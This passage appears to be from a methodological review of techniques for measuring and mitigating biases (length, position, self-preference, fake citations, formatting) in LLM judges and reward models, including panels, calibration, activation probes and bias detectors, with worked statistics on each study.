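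Judges with no known link can still share a preference. In Soumik's formatting test, Gemini, Claude and Llama all chose markdown much more often than the human readers did. A panel of those three could wrongly confirm that headings make an answer better, even though the models come from different companies.

### Agreement among judges as the target

Some methods are designed to correct judges without human labels by bringing their verdicts closer together. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) does this with Elo ratings, a chess system in which players gain points for winning, and more for beating a stronger opponent. A small neural network uses the two answers being compared and the judge's own answer to the same question to set how many points the verdict is worth and how far to soften it. Training pulls each judge's ratings towards the average of ten judges' ordinary ratings.

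They tested the result on 100 new prompts with human labels.

| Ratings | Spread between judges (rating points) | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Each judge's ordinary ratings | 194.0 | 0.651 |
| UDA | 71.0 | 0.812 |
| UDA without the judge's own answer | 65.6 | 0.510 |
| Average of all ten judges' ordinary ratings | – | 0.89 |

*From Zhang and colleagues.*

The third row shows why a mitigation needs to be measured against something other than its training target. That version brought the judges' ratings closest together, as it was trained to do, but its ratings matched human judgments less well than the uncorrected ones did. The spread is also measured in rating points, so it could fall because the network made every update smaller, even if the judges still ranked the models differently.

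Measured against human labels, the full version of UDA does well, but plain averaging does better. Anyone who has run all ten judges could average their ordinary ratings and get a correlation of 0.89, so UDA would mainly be useful to someone who can run only one judge. These correlations are uncertain because they are based on the ratings of only ten models.

Zhang and colleagues tested on new prompts but used the same ten judges and ten answer-writing models as in training, although they describe the test as evidence of transfer to unseen judges. They acknowledge that if most judges share a preference for wordy answers, pulling the other judges towards the average may reinforce that preference.

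*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tries to deal directly with preferences that judges share. It models each judge's score as a mixture of the answer's hidden quality and other hidden factors, such as length, that affect several judges at once. The method uses the way judges' scores rise and fall together to separate these factors, then keeps the one it treats as quality.

CARE-SVD, the simpler version, treats the strongest shared factor as quality by default. If the judges respond more strongly to length than to accuracy, it will keep length and discard accuracy. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated answers to identify the right factor when this default is in doubt. That seems wise whenever evaluators suspect a bias, since they can't tell from the scores alone which factor is quality.

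CARE was tested against the reference labels of 12 data sets, using 11 to 20 small judges. CARE-SVD had the lowest error on all six data sets that use numerical scores. The headline error reduction of 26.8% is less impressive than it sounds, because it is relative to majority voting and comes from UltraFeedback, whose ratings GPT-4 supplied. Compared with a plain average of the judges' scores, the reduction on that data set was 9%.

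| Data set | Plain average | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.551 | 0.580 | 0.564 |
| CivilComments | 0.690 | 0.778 | 0.749 |
| PKU-BETTER | 0.726 | 0.691 | 0.779 |
| PKU-SAFER | 0.717 | 0.690 | 0.731 |
| SHP | 0.634 | 0.543 | 0.695 |
| Summarize | 0.683 | 0.695 | 0.814 |

*Accuracy on the classification and preference data sets, from Zhao and colleagues.*

CARE-Tensor, a more complex version, beat the plain average on all six of these, while CARE-SVD did worse than the average on three. On SHP, CARE-SVD did 15 points worse than CARE-Tensor. A team with no labels couldn't tell which version was better, so even a method designed to work without labels needs some for the final test.

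Zhao and colleagues also measured how far the combined scores moved when the original answers were replaced with the fake-citation versions from the set that Guiming Chen's group published. The scores moved by an average of 0.325 points out of 10 with plain averaging and 0.233 with CARE. This shows that CARE's scores are more stable, but not that they are more accurate on those answers.

Another approach is to let judges discuss their verdicts. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had one model give a verdict and a second criticise it, with instructions that encouraged disagreement. The first model could then revise its verdict, and the exchange ran for three rounds. The researchers measured how often the final verdict stayed the same when they swapped the order of the answers, lengthened one, claimed that most people preferred one, or asked for reasoning first.

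Consistency fell after the first round of debate for every pair of models and every bias tested. With DeepSeek-V3 in both roles, the share of MT-Bench verdicts that stayed the same when the answers were swapped fell from 0.821 to 0.715 and did not recover over two more rounds. Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias. That may be right, but a critic told to disagree could also make verdicts more random, which would also lower all four measures. Repeating the debates on unaltered pairs would separate the two explanations.

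The study also tested a "meta-judge" that reads several judges' verdicts and either picks one or writes its own. It was about as consistent as a single judge, and using more judges reduced position bias. The study didn't measure agreement with people, even though one of its two data sets has human labels, so it can't show whether debate made the verdicts less accurate.

### Using a panel as the gold standard

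*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a panel of judges to measure self-preference. The score is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the panel gives the same answers. Subtracting the panel's rate is meant to avoid counting good work as bias, like the control that substitutes another model's wrong answer. When Qwen2.5-72B judged its answers against Llama-3.1-70B's, it gave its own a win rate of 52.3% and the panel gave them 54.5%, so its score was −2.2 points.

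The panel consisted of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. If the panel favours a judge's answers as much as the judge does, the score is zero and the bias goes unnoticed. Chen and colleagues therefore chose judges from other model families for their main tests. They also removed DeepSeek-V3 from the panel in a later experiment because it had rewritten the answers.

The score depends on which models are on the panel. When Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-8B each judged the other's answers against its own, they scored 0.4 and 21.6 points with the full three-member panel. Without DeepSeek-V3, they scored 3.3 and 18.7.

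Both pairs of scores add up to 22.0 because, without ties, the two models' win rates sum to 100% under any panel. If one model's win rate is higher under a different panel, the other's is lower by the same amount. The total therefore depends only on how much the two judges disagree, and the choice of panel affects only how it is split between them.

After DeepSeek-V3 rewrote all the answers in a more attractive style, the scores fell to 1.4 and 7.2. The larger model's score improved by 1.9 points, less than the 2.9 points it had moved when one panel member was removed. The smaller model's score improved by 11.5 points, which is too much to dismiss in this way. The two scores' total fell from 22.0 to 8.6. No change of panel could cause that drop, but noisier verdicts could.

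Chen and colleagues checked the panel against people on 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models. The panel gave the larger model a win rate of 66% and people gave it 63%, but the panel and people agreed on only 74% of the individual pairs. Independent verdicts at those win rates would agree on 54%, so Cohen's kappa is about 0.43. Win rates can be similar despite many errors, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Both answers in each pair came from the same model family, so this check can't show whether the panel favours one family over another.

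### Correcting a win rate with a small labelled sample

A small set of human labels can correct a win rate even if the judge is unreliable. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method that epidemiologists use for imperfect screening tests. The method uses the labelled sample to estimate the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of a model's true wins that the judge counts as wins, and its specificity, which is the share of the model's true losses that the judge counts as losses.

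If the true win rate is *θ*, the judge will report on average

*p* = sensitivity × *θ* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *θ*).

Solving for *θ* gives

*θ* = (*p* + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose the sensitivity is 0.9, the specificity is 0.7 and the judge's labels give a win rate of 0.66. The corrected rate is (0.66 − 0.3)/0.6 = 0.60. To check this, take 100 comparisons of which the model truly won 60. The judge labels 54 of those wins and 12 of the 40 losses as wins, for a total of 66.

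This judge overstates any true win rate below 75% and understates any above it. It also compresses differences, so true rates of 60% and 70% would appear as 66% and 72%.

The correction adds uncertainty because the sensitivity and specificity are estimates. With 1,000 judged comparisons and 200 labelled ones, half wins and half losses, Lee and colleagues' formula implies a margin of error of about ±10 points on the corrected 60%. The uncorrected 66% has a margin of only ±3 points, but its interval doesn't contain the true rate. In one of their examples, about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. The corrected rate in that example is zero, where part of the interval is cut off, so it isn't a good guide for planning. In their tests on Chatbot Arena, the average interval width ranged from 18 to 27 points.

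People could instead label 200 randomly chosen comparisons and ignore the judge. The margin of error would be about ±7 points, narrower than the corrected estimate's. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before the judge's extra verdicts make up for the uncertainty that the correction adds. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Arena data was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval.

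The correction is more attractive when an evaluator can use one labelled sample for many models. It accounts for differences in the models' true win rates, whereas subtracting the judge's average error on the labelled sample does not. For example, if the true win rate on that sample was 50%, the judge above would report 60%, an error of 10 points. Subtracting 10 points from the new model's 66% gives 56%, but its true win rate is 60%.

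### Why one correction may not fit every model

Applying the same correction to every model requires the judge to have the same sensitivity and specificity for each one, and a length preference violates this. A judge that favors long answers will recognize more of a wordy model's true wins, but it will also mistake more of that model's losses for wins.

Suppose two models each have a true win rate of 60%, but one writes long answers and the other writes short ones. Averaged across both models, the judge's sensitivity is 0.9 and its specificity is 0.7, as before.

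| | Long answers | Short answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True win rate | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.85 | |
| Specificity | 0.60 | 0.80 | |
| Win rate the judge reports | 73% | 59% | 14 points |
| After the shared correction | 72% | 48% | 23 points |
| After separate corrections | 60% | 60% | 0 |

*An invented example. The gaps come from unrounded figures.*

The shared correction makes the unfair gap larger. It divides every difference in reported win rates by 0.6, including differences that come from bias.

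Lee and colleagues could not have seen this problem in their Arena tests because they estimated the judge's error rates separately for each model, from a random tenth of that model's comparisons. They acknowledge that length or style may affect the error rates, and suggest estimating them separately for short and long answers, then combining the results. Splitting the same number of labels evenly between two groups increases the uncertainty from the labels in each group by a factor of about 1.4.

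The same labels can test a length mitigation. Before the mitigation, the judge in this example wrongly counts 40% of the wordy model's losses as wins, compared with 20% of the concise model's. If the mitigation works, the two rates should get closer without the judge missing more true wins. With 100 labelled losses for each model, the margin of error on the difference between the rates is about ±12 points, which is small enough to detect the original 20-point gap but too large to confirm that it has closed completely.

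## Checking whether the preference survives in another form

A mitigation can pass tests on new questions, new judges and trusted labels even if the judge still responds to the same thing through a different cue. Language researchers found this problem in word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar ways lie close together.

Word embeddings trained on news articles pick up stereotypes. Researchers usually measured a word's gender bias by how far its embedding lay toward "she" or "he" along the line between them. Two published methods reduced this measure. One set it to zero for every word without an explicit gender. The other trained new embeddings that concentrated gender information in a single coordinate, which users could then drop.

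Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, checked whether debiasing had removed the gender information. They took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words by the original measure and clustered their debiased versions into two groups. With the first method, the groups matched the original leanings 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 words and tested it on 4,000 others. It predicted the original leaning correctly 88.9% of the time with the first method (98.3% before) and 96.5% with the second (98.7% before). For example, "nurse" no longer leaned towards "she", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

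A mitigation that lowers a judge's bias score can hide a preference in the same way, but the comparison with embeddings has limits. Other systems use embeddings as input, so leftover gender information can do harm later. A judge produces verdicts, and it often needs to detect a feature to judge well, as it must detect length to recognise padding. Finding a feature inside a judge is therefore weak evidence that the feature affects its verdicts. Some of what Gonen and Goldberg recovered may also be ordinary word meaning, since "nurse" and "receptionist" name related jobs regardless of gender.

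### From new wording to activations

It makes sense to start with verdicts and look inside the model last. For a prompt that warns a judge about bracketed citations, the tests might be:

| Test | Example | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Same cue, new wording | "Smith (2020) found" instead of "[3]" | The warning works only on one format |
| Related cue | "As any standard textbook confirms" | The preference for authority remains |
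| New domain | Medical answers, after tuning on general knowledge | The warning works only on some subjects |
| Scores or token probabilities | The cited version still gains probability | The preference is too weak to change these verdicts but may change closer ones |
| Internal activations | The cue still predicts and drives score changes | The judge still uses the cue |

*An invented plan.*

Each new cue also needs a measurement without the mitigation. Suppose the warning lowers the bias score for bracketed citations from +0.40 to +0.05, and the score for the textbook phrase is +0.28 afterwards. If the phrase's score was +0.30 before the warning, the warning barely reduced an existing preference. If it was +0.10, the preference has shifted to the new cue. If a judge never responded to a cue, we learn nothing about the mitigation from a low score afterwards.

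The related cues can come from an existing collection of biases. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* covers twelve, so a tester could tune a mitigation on authority and hold back assertive wording and majority opinion for testing. The favourable and unfavourable versions of a cue also count as different cues. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, a note that most reviewers disliked an answer lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 1.56 points out of 10 on average, but a note that most reviewers liked it also lowered the score, by about 0.46. A correction that added a fixed number of points whenever a note mentioned reviewers would be too large for one version or too small for the other.

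Testing in new domains matters because the size of an effect can vary widely between them. Attributing an answer to a member of a disliked group lowered its score by 0.55 points on school mathematics and by 2.03 on BBQ, a benchmark about social stereotypes. A test using only mathematics would have found about a quarter of the effect seen on BBQ.

A preference can fail to show up in a judge's verdicts when the pairs aren't close. Suppose a judge gives an answer a 12% chance of beating its rival, and a fake citation raises this to 38%. The answer still loses, but the citation has added 1.5 to its log-odds, enough to change the verdict on many closer pairs. The same can happen with scores. A judge that puts 10% of its probability on a score of 7, 60% on 8 and 30% on 9 will usually print 8. If those probabilities shift to 35%, 60% and 5%, it will still usually print 8, even though the average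 has fallen from 8.2 to 7.7.

With open models, a tester can also read these probabilities at each layer. *Beyond Hidden-Layer Manipulation* (2025) measured them for stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers to multiple-choice prompts. The gap between the two probabilities peaked in layers 15 to 20 of a Llama model and 12 to 15 of a Qwen model. The paper studied social bias in answers rather than judging, but the same method would work for a judge choosing between A and B.

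### Hiding who wrote an answer

In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) tried to reduce self-preference by making a judge's own answers harder for it to recognise. Models answered multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles, giving a short reason for each choice. The judge then compared its own answer with another model's. They focused on cases where the judge had chosen the wrong option and the other model the right one. In these cases, judges were more likely to prefer an answer they identified as their own in a separate test (correlation of 0.63).

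In the first mitigation, another model replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. All five original judges became more accurate, as did four others tested later.

| Judge | Picks the right answer, original | Two words replaced | Recognises its own answer, original | Two words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
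| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

*The four additional judges, from Mahbub and Feng. The first two columns of figures cover only cases where the judge's own answer was wrong.*

The swaps could have worked by making the answers worse, and Mahbub and Feng ran two good controls for this. They had each judge compare answers by two other models with and without the same swaps, and the judge's preferences moved much less. They also had thirty annotators compare 500 answers before and after the swaps, with five judgments on each, and the annotators showed no detectable preference.

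The gain in accuracy is better established than the explanation that it comes from reduced self-recognition. Mistral gained the most accuracy even though it rarely recognised its own answers to begin with. In a similar test on code, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy against GPT-3.5 rose from 23% to 55% after restyling, while its self-recognition stayed at about 14%. That result doesn't fit the explanation either, though it probably rests on only 22 cases.

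The study also drops verdicts that change with the order of the answers. If a judge is right on 28 cases and wrong on 72, and ten of the wrong verdicts become inconsistent, its measured accuracy rises from 28% to 31% with no new correct verdicts. Comparing the number of dropped verdicts before and after the swaps would rule this out.

Accuracy fell somewhat when the judge's own answer was the right one. Overall accuracy rose for six of the nine judges but fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3.

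Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove all stylistic differences by having the judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. Instead, the judges more often recognised their own answers and more often chose their own wrong answers. Their explanation is that a judge can prefer an answer for its style or because it agrees with the content, and that it relies on this "shared belief" once style no longer distinguishes the answers. They conclude that completely removing the preference isn't plausible, because the judge's verdicts would have to be independent of what it believes to be correct.

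The experiment set the two influences against each other by showing each judge its own option with the rival's reasoning, and the rival's option with the judge's own reasoning. The three stronger judges moved towards the rival's correct option when their own reasoning supported it, while the two weaker ones moved away from it.

Shared belief probably explains much of the remaining preference, but it can't easily explain the increase, because the judge already agreed with its own answer before the paraphrasing. The stronger judges favored their own style, so giving both answers that style should have weakened the preference. A judge may write a poor paraphrase of reasoning it disagrees with. Having a third model compare the original and paraphrased versions would test this, but the published quality checks focus on the synonym swaps.

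It's also doubtful that favoring an answer because it shares the judge's belief should count as self-preference. Testing the judge on another model's answer with the same wrong option, as Roytburg and colleagues did, would show how much of the remaining preference depends on authorship. If little of it does, the remedy is to improve the judge's reading comprehension rather than disguise the answers further.

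### Locating a bias in activations

*Inside the Unfair Judge* looks for biases in the activations of three open judges. The researchers give the judge a clean answer and the same answer with a cue added, and record its activations at the last token in every layer. They subtract one set of activations from the other and summarise the differences across many answers as a single direction. They also fit a boundary between clean and biased activations and take the direction perpendicular to it. The two methods gave similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.55 to 0.65, whereas unrelated directions would have a similarity close to zero.

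The researchers then changed the activations to see whether the score would change. They use steering as a probe and don't propose it as a mitigation, which is sensible because it badly over-corrected for self-preference. Adding the direction while the judge read a clean answer shifted the score as the cue would have done. Subtracting it while the judge read a biased answer returned the score close to its original value. A random direction of the same size had less than about a tenth of the effect. So the direction can change the score, although the judge may also reach the same result in other ways.

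The biases overlap somewhat. A direction fitted on a different bias had an effect 2 to 2.5 times smaller than that of the matching direction, but still 2.8 to 4.5 times larger than that of a random one. This suggests that correcting for one bias might partly reduce another. A more direct test would fit a direction on six of the seven biases and use it to try to restore scores distorted by the seventh.

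The study's other test of generality measures how well a predictor identifies cues that will lower a score by at least a point. It reports the AUC, the chance that the predictor ranks a random case with such a drop above a random case without one, where 0.5 is guessing. On three benchmarks absent from training, a simple predictor using the bias directions scored 0.82, compared with 0.63 for a language model given only the text. A more complex predictor did better during development (0.93) but worse on the new benchmarks (0.75). These benchmarks covered new subjects but used the same seven kinds of cue, so the 0.82 doesn't show whether the predictor would work on unfamiliar biases.

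A classifier using the judge's activations could tell clean answers from negatively biased ones with an AUC of about 0.97, even when the judge's score hadn't changed. A mitigation may therefore have worked even if the cue is still detectable in the activations. To conclude that it failed, the tester has to show that the cue still predicts score changes or that steering along its direction still causes them.

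The opposite mistake is to check only the direction that the mitigation removed. Each bias occupied about three to five directions in a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B, and the steering used only one. A judge can show no trace of the cue along that direction and still encode it in the others, much as "nurse" did. The tester should fit new directions to the corrected judge instead of reusing the old ones.

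### A detector trained on four biases

Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, trained a separate model to detect bias in a judge's verdicts. The detector reads the answers and the judge's choice, decides whether a bias affected that choice, and writes out its reasoning. If it finds a bias, the judge reads the reasoning and decides again. The detector was trained on 1,670 examples covering length, position, majority opinion and tone. Across eight judges, the 8-billion-parameter detector raised the judges' accuracy by an average of 18.5 points.

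Most of that came from length, where accuracy rose by 37.2 points on average and Llama-3.1-8B's went from 20.2% to 92.0%. In these pairs, the correct option was a bare final answer of about two tokens and the wrong one was a worked solution of about 139, so a judge that always chose the shorter option would score 100%.

The published figures show that the gain can't come only from removing a length preference. Yang and colleagues also report how often the judge was right on both the bare answer and a matching pair in which the correct option showed its working. With the detector, Llama was right on both 44.0% of the time. It was wrong on 8% of the bare answers, so it was right on at most 52% of the matching pairs. If the detector had only removed the effect of length, Llama's accuracy on the bare answers should have been about 52%, not 92%. Either the detector had learned to favour short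 answers, or it was solving the mathematics itself.

Yang and colleagues use two tests to support their claim that their bias detector generalises. With the detector, Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy rose from 71.2% to 79.6% on factual questions, a new domain for the length bias. The detector also helped when a majority opinion favoured the longer answer, but this case combines two biases from its training, and neither test includes a new kind of bias.

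Yin and colleagues supplied the missing test when they compared the detector with their own prompts.

| Bias | In the detector's training? | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Yes | +3.8 | +2.2 | +13.0 |
| Position | Yes | −5.4 | −3.8 | −23.3 |
| Majority opinion | Yes | +1.0 | +3.0 | +2.4 |
| Tone | Yes | +1.2 | +2.0 | +3.4 |
| Authority | No | +2.4 | +6.4 | +10.8 |
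| Confident wording | No | 0.0 | −1.0 | −1.2 |
| Formatting | No | −2.6 | −1.2 | −2.6 |

*Change in points when the detector reviews the verdict, calculated from the results of Yin and colleagues. The position row shows consistency across orders and the others show accuracy.*

The detector made results worse in five of the nine cases with new biases, and Yin and colleagues conclude that its training doesn't transfer reliably. The losses on confident wording were only five or six verdicts in 500, but results on formatting got worse for all three judges. But in the same table, the largest losses were on position, which was in the training data, and the detector did well on authority, which wasn't. The three judges are also newer than the eight in the original study, where consistency on position rose by 7.2 points on average. The detector may therefore have trouble with new judges as well as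 new biases.

A prompt can't name a bias that nobody has identified, so it can only ask for a general review. Asking Claude to review its own verdicts in general terms raised its accuracy on the length pairs only from 94.0% to 94.8%, compared with 98.6% when the prompt named length. On tone, the general prompt did as well as the specific one. A general review may therefore help with some unidentified biases, but its success on one bias doesn't reliably predict its success on another.

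### Training on quality instead of naming the biases

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that trains a reward model to ignore spurious features without listing them. Crome adds two kinds of training pairs. For the first, a language model names the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of them. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. The second kind pairs two existing answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Since neither answer is useful for that question, the reward model should learn to ignore their remaining differences.

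The main test was fair because it used 23 kinds of alteration that were not in the training, including paraphrases and irrelevant code. With Gemma-2-9B, Crome beat RRM, a rival training method, on 21 of them. But its accuracy still fell by 19.78% from the ordinary benchmark to the altered one, against 21.54% for RRM, so by this measure it is only slightly more robust. Most of Crome's lead on altered texts comes from its higher accuracy on unaltered ones (87.8% against 82.5%). About three quarters of the lead would remain if both models had lost the same share of their accuracy.

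It also did worse than RRM on some chat questions. With Qwen2.5-7B, its accuracy was 61.7% on the "hard" set, which includes deliberately misleading answers, while RRM's was 64.8%. A reward model that had stopped relying on surface features should do well on that set.

Srivastava and colleagues prove that their training can identify the real causes of quality even with many unknown spurious features. The proof assumes perfect rewrites and that changing a quality never changes a spurious feature. Length violates the second assumption because adding a missing step makes an answer longer. The pairs with unrelated questions are partly meant to address this, but the proof doesn't cover them. A tester would still want padded and truncated pairs to check whether the reward model has separated length from completeness.

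### A bound on biases nobody specified

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) makes the strongest claim, since its method, CaLLM, is supposed to limit even biases that nobody has named. CaLLM uses human verdicts on a set of past comparisons to adjust the judge's stated confidence, without changing the judge itself.

Let *f*(*X*) be the judge's confidence that people will prefer the first answer, and let *Y* be 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. A group *g* is any set of comparisons, such as those in which the first answer is longer. The paper divides confidence into bands and defines the bias for a group as the largest average error in any band *I*:

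bias(*g*) = max over *I* of | E[*Y* − *f*(*X*) | *X* in *g*, *f*(*X*) in *I*] |.

If the judge predicts an 80% chance that people will choose the first answer in a group of comparisons where that answer is longer, and people choose it 65% of the time, the bias is at least 0.15. Multicalibration means keeping this error small for many groups at once.

The guarantee is conditional because the calibrator uses only the judge's confidence and a numerical summary of the two answers, and it can correct an error only if the pattern shows up in these. Part of the bound is a product of two quantities, how much of the judge's error the summary fails to capture and how much of the group membership it fails to capture, so this part is small if either quantity is small. On the PKU data set, for example, the position error fell from 12.3% to 2.8% even though the summary predicted an answer's position no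 better than chance.

The bound also divides this product by the group's share of the data. A product of 0.01 allows a bias of 0.02 in a group that makes up 50% of the comparisons and 0.20 in one that makes up 5%. The paper proves that this term can't be removed in general unless someone names the group.

| Data set | Comparisons | Length, uncorrected | CaLLM | CaLLM with named groups | Unspecified groups, uncorrected | CaLLM |
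|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU | 73,900 | 22.5 | 5.6 | 2.8 | 12.3 | 3.9 |
| Arena | 53,800 | 16.2 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 16.1 | 3.3 |
| PPE | 10,200 | 16.1 | 7.5 | 4.0 | 15.0 | 7.2 |
| RewardBench | 3,000 | 13.1 | 5.2 | 4.7 | 13.8 | 8.0 |
| MT-Bench | 709 | 16.2 | 13.5 | 12.3 | 21.7 | 18.8 |

*Largest calibration error in any group, in percent, from *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge*. Lower is better.*

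The median reduction was about 60% for length, 64% for position and 46% for favouring the judge's own model family, but the reduction was very small with only 709 comparisons. Naming the groups roughly halved the remaining length error on the three largest data sets, so a tester who suspects a bias should name it.

For unspecified groups, the median reduction was 52%. This test favours the calibrator, because the researchers formed the 1,000 groups from embeddings of the question and answers, and the calibrator's summary comes from the same answer embeddings, so it can probably distinguish these groups. Groups based on something the embeddings represent badly, such as whether a cited source exists, would be a harder test.

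Accuracy also rose by 4.6 points on average. Some of this gain may have little to do with bias, because a calibrator that takes the answers as input can learn which ones people prefer and act as a second judge. Fitting it without the original judge's confidence would show how accurate it is on its own.

More importantly, the definition measures disagreement with human verdicts. If voters and the judge overrate fake citations equally, the error is zero even though the preference remains. The guarantee also covers only comparisons like those used for calibration. Fake citations might be too rare in the calibration data to affect the fit, then become common once developers learn that they help answers win.

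Counterfactual pairs can test whether the preference survives. CaLLM's correction depends on the text of both answers, unlike a fixed length adjustment, so the tester can run new pairs through the judge and calibrator together. If adding a fake citation still raises the corrected confidence, the preference has survived, even if the scores are well calibrated on average.

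## Measuring damage to the benchmark

A mitigation can make the benchmark worse even if it removes the preference it targets. The damage takes four forms, and each needs its own measurement.

| What the mitigation does | What to measure | Sign of damage |
|---|---|---|
| Penalises real quality | Accuracy when the better answer has the feature, and when it lacks it | Accuracy is lower when the better answer has the feature |
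| Increases another bias | Signed bias scores for a fixed list of other features, before and after | A score moves away from its target |
| Separates models less well | Results for models whose order is already known | The benchmark needs more questions to find the right order |
| Opens a new way to game the score | Quality of answers trained or selected with the corrected judge | The judge's score rises while a held-out evaluator's stalls or falls |

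### Good answers that lose marks

A length correction can lower the scores of answers that are longer because they are better, as happened on SummEval and Nectar. Overall accuracy may not reveal this. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) compares several corrections on RM-Bench, whose answer pairs vary style separately from quality. One correction subtracts a fixed penalty per character, and another fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts the fitted value.

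| Reward model | Correction | Better answer has more style | Same style | Better answer is plainer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | None | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| FsfairX | Fixed penalty | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 | 73.0 |
| FsfairX | Fitted curve | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | 71.3 |
| GRM | None | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 | 68.0 |
| GRM | Fixed penalty | 84.0 | 71.6 | 51.3 | 68.9 |
| GRM | Fitted curve | 69.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 68.9 |

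*Accuracy in percent, from Shinoda and colleagues.*

The fitted curve left FsfairX's overall accuracy unchanged but reversed its bias. Before the correction, FsfairX was 39 points more accurate when the better answer was the more stylish one than when it was the plainer one. Afterward, it was 20 points less accurate. The same method shrank GRM's gap from 41 points to under 3, which is close to what a tester would want.

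Shinoda and colleagues count any fall in the first column of scores as a drawback. But some fall is unavoidable, because a model biased toward style gets some of those pairs right for the wrong reason. The fall becomes damage when accuracy on those pairs drops below accuracy on the plain pairs, or when accuracy on pairs of the same style also drops. Their method, which fixes the activations of under 2% of the model's neurons, avoids the trade-off on FsfairX mainly by changing very little. Its three scores are 89.0, 75.7 and 49.0.

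### When agreement and another bias both rise

Soumik's combined mitigation (rubric, reasoning and order swap) raised the length scores of four of the five judges, but it produced the study's highest agreement with people.

| Judge | Agreement with people, MT-Bench | Accuracy, LLMBar | Length bias, padded pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | .660 → .655 | .835 → .765 | +0.40 → +0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | .580 → .695 | .740 → .780 | −0.12 → +0.14 |
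| GPT-4o | .650 → .657 | .734 → .653 | −0.04 → +0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 | .650 → .695 | .665 → .535 | +0.44 → +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | .635 → .710 | .800 → .810 | +0.24 → +0.36 |

*Before → after the combined mitigation, from Soumik. LLMBar accuracy counts ties as errors.*

Claude's gain in agreement is well established. Of the 400 MT-Bench verdicts, the mitigation corrected 69 and turned 23 correct ones wrong. For GPT-4o the numbers were 42 and 39, so there is no sign that the mitigation helped.

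The length scores are much less certain. With 50 pairs and few ties, each has a margin of error of about ±0.28, so neither of Claude's scores is clearly different from zero. The change between them is easier to measure because both come from the same pairs. Claude's rise of 0.26 is a net shift of 13 steps towards the longer answer, where moving from a choice to a tie is one step and reversing a choice is two. If 13 verdicts moved one step that way and none moved back, the shift would be very unlikely to be due to chance. If 30 moved that way and 17 moved back, a split that uneven would happen by chance about 8% of the time. Soumik has released the individual verdicts, so anyone can count how many moved each way.

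If the rise is real, one explanation is that two of the rubric's five criteria, completeness and depth of reasoning, encourage judges to reward length. But GPT-4o's score rose to +0.26 with step-by-step reasoning alone, so the rubric can't fully explain its result. Fewer ties can't explain Claude's result, because they would strengthen an existing preference but not reverse it. A tester who reported only the size of the bias would have missed this reversal, because 0.12 and 0.14 are nearly equal.

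Agreement with people can even rise because of the bias. Suppose people preferred the longer answer in 180 of 300 pairs and the shorter one in the other 120, and a judge agrees with them 60% of the time in both groups. If a mitigation raises agreement to 80% in the first group and lowers it to 50% in the second, overall agreement rises to 68%, although the judge has become worse at recognising good short answers. Splitting MT-Bench agreement by whether people preferred the longer or shorter answer would show whether Claude's gain arose this way.

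Until someone does that, it is reasonable to conclude that the mitigation makes Claude better at predicting human preferences on MT-Bench but does not correct for length. An evaluator could use it to compare models that write answers of similar length, but should run more padded pairs before comparing models whose answers differ greatly in length. There's little reason to use it with GPT-4o.

Step-by-step reasoning alone may be the better choice for Claude. It gave most of the gain in agreement (.652) and a higher LLMBar accuracy (.870), with a length score of +0.06. It also lowered Claude's formatting bias from 0.68 to 0.49, while the combined mitigation raised it to 0.73.

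### Weaker separation and changed rankings

A benchmark also has to tell models apart. Suppose a model beats the baseline on 60% of questions. If a mitigation turns a random half of the verdicts into coin flips, the win rate falls to 55%, and the benchmark needs about four times as many questions to detect the lead with the same confidence. If the mitigation instead turns those verdicts into ties worth half a win each, the score is also 55%, but ties add less noise, so about twice the original number of questions is enough.

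Separating models reliably is weak evidence that a benchmark measures quality, since a judge that only counted words would reliably separate a wordy model from a terse one. The tester therefore needs models whose quality ranking is known independently of the judge, such as a model and a version weakened by removing its access to a reference text. Two batches of answers from the same model are a useful negative control, because the benchmark should not separate them.

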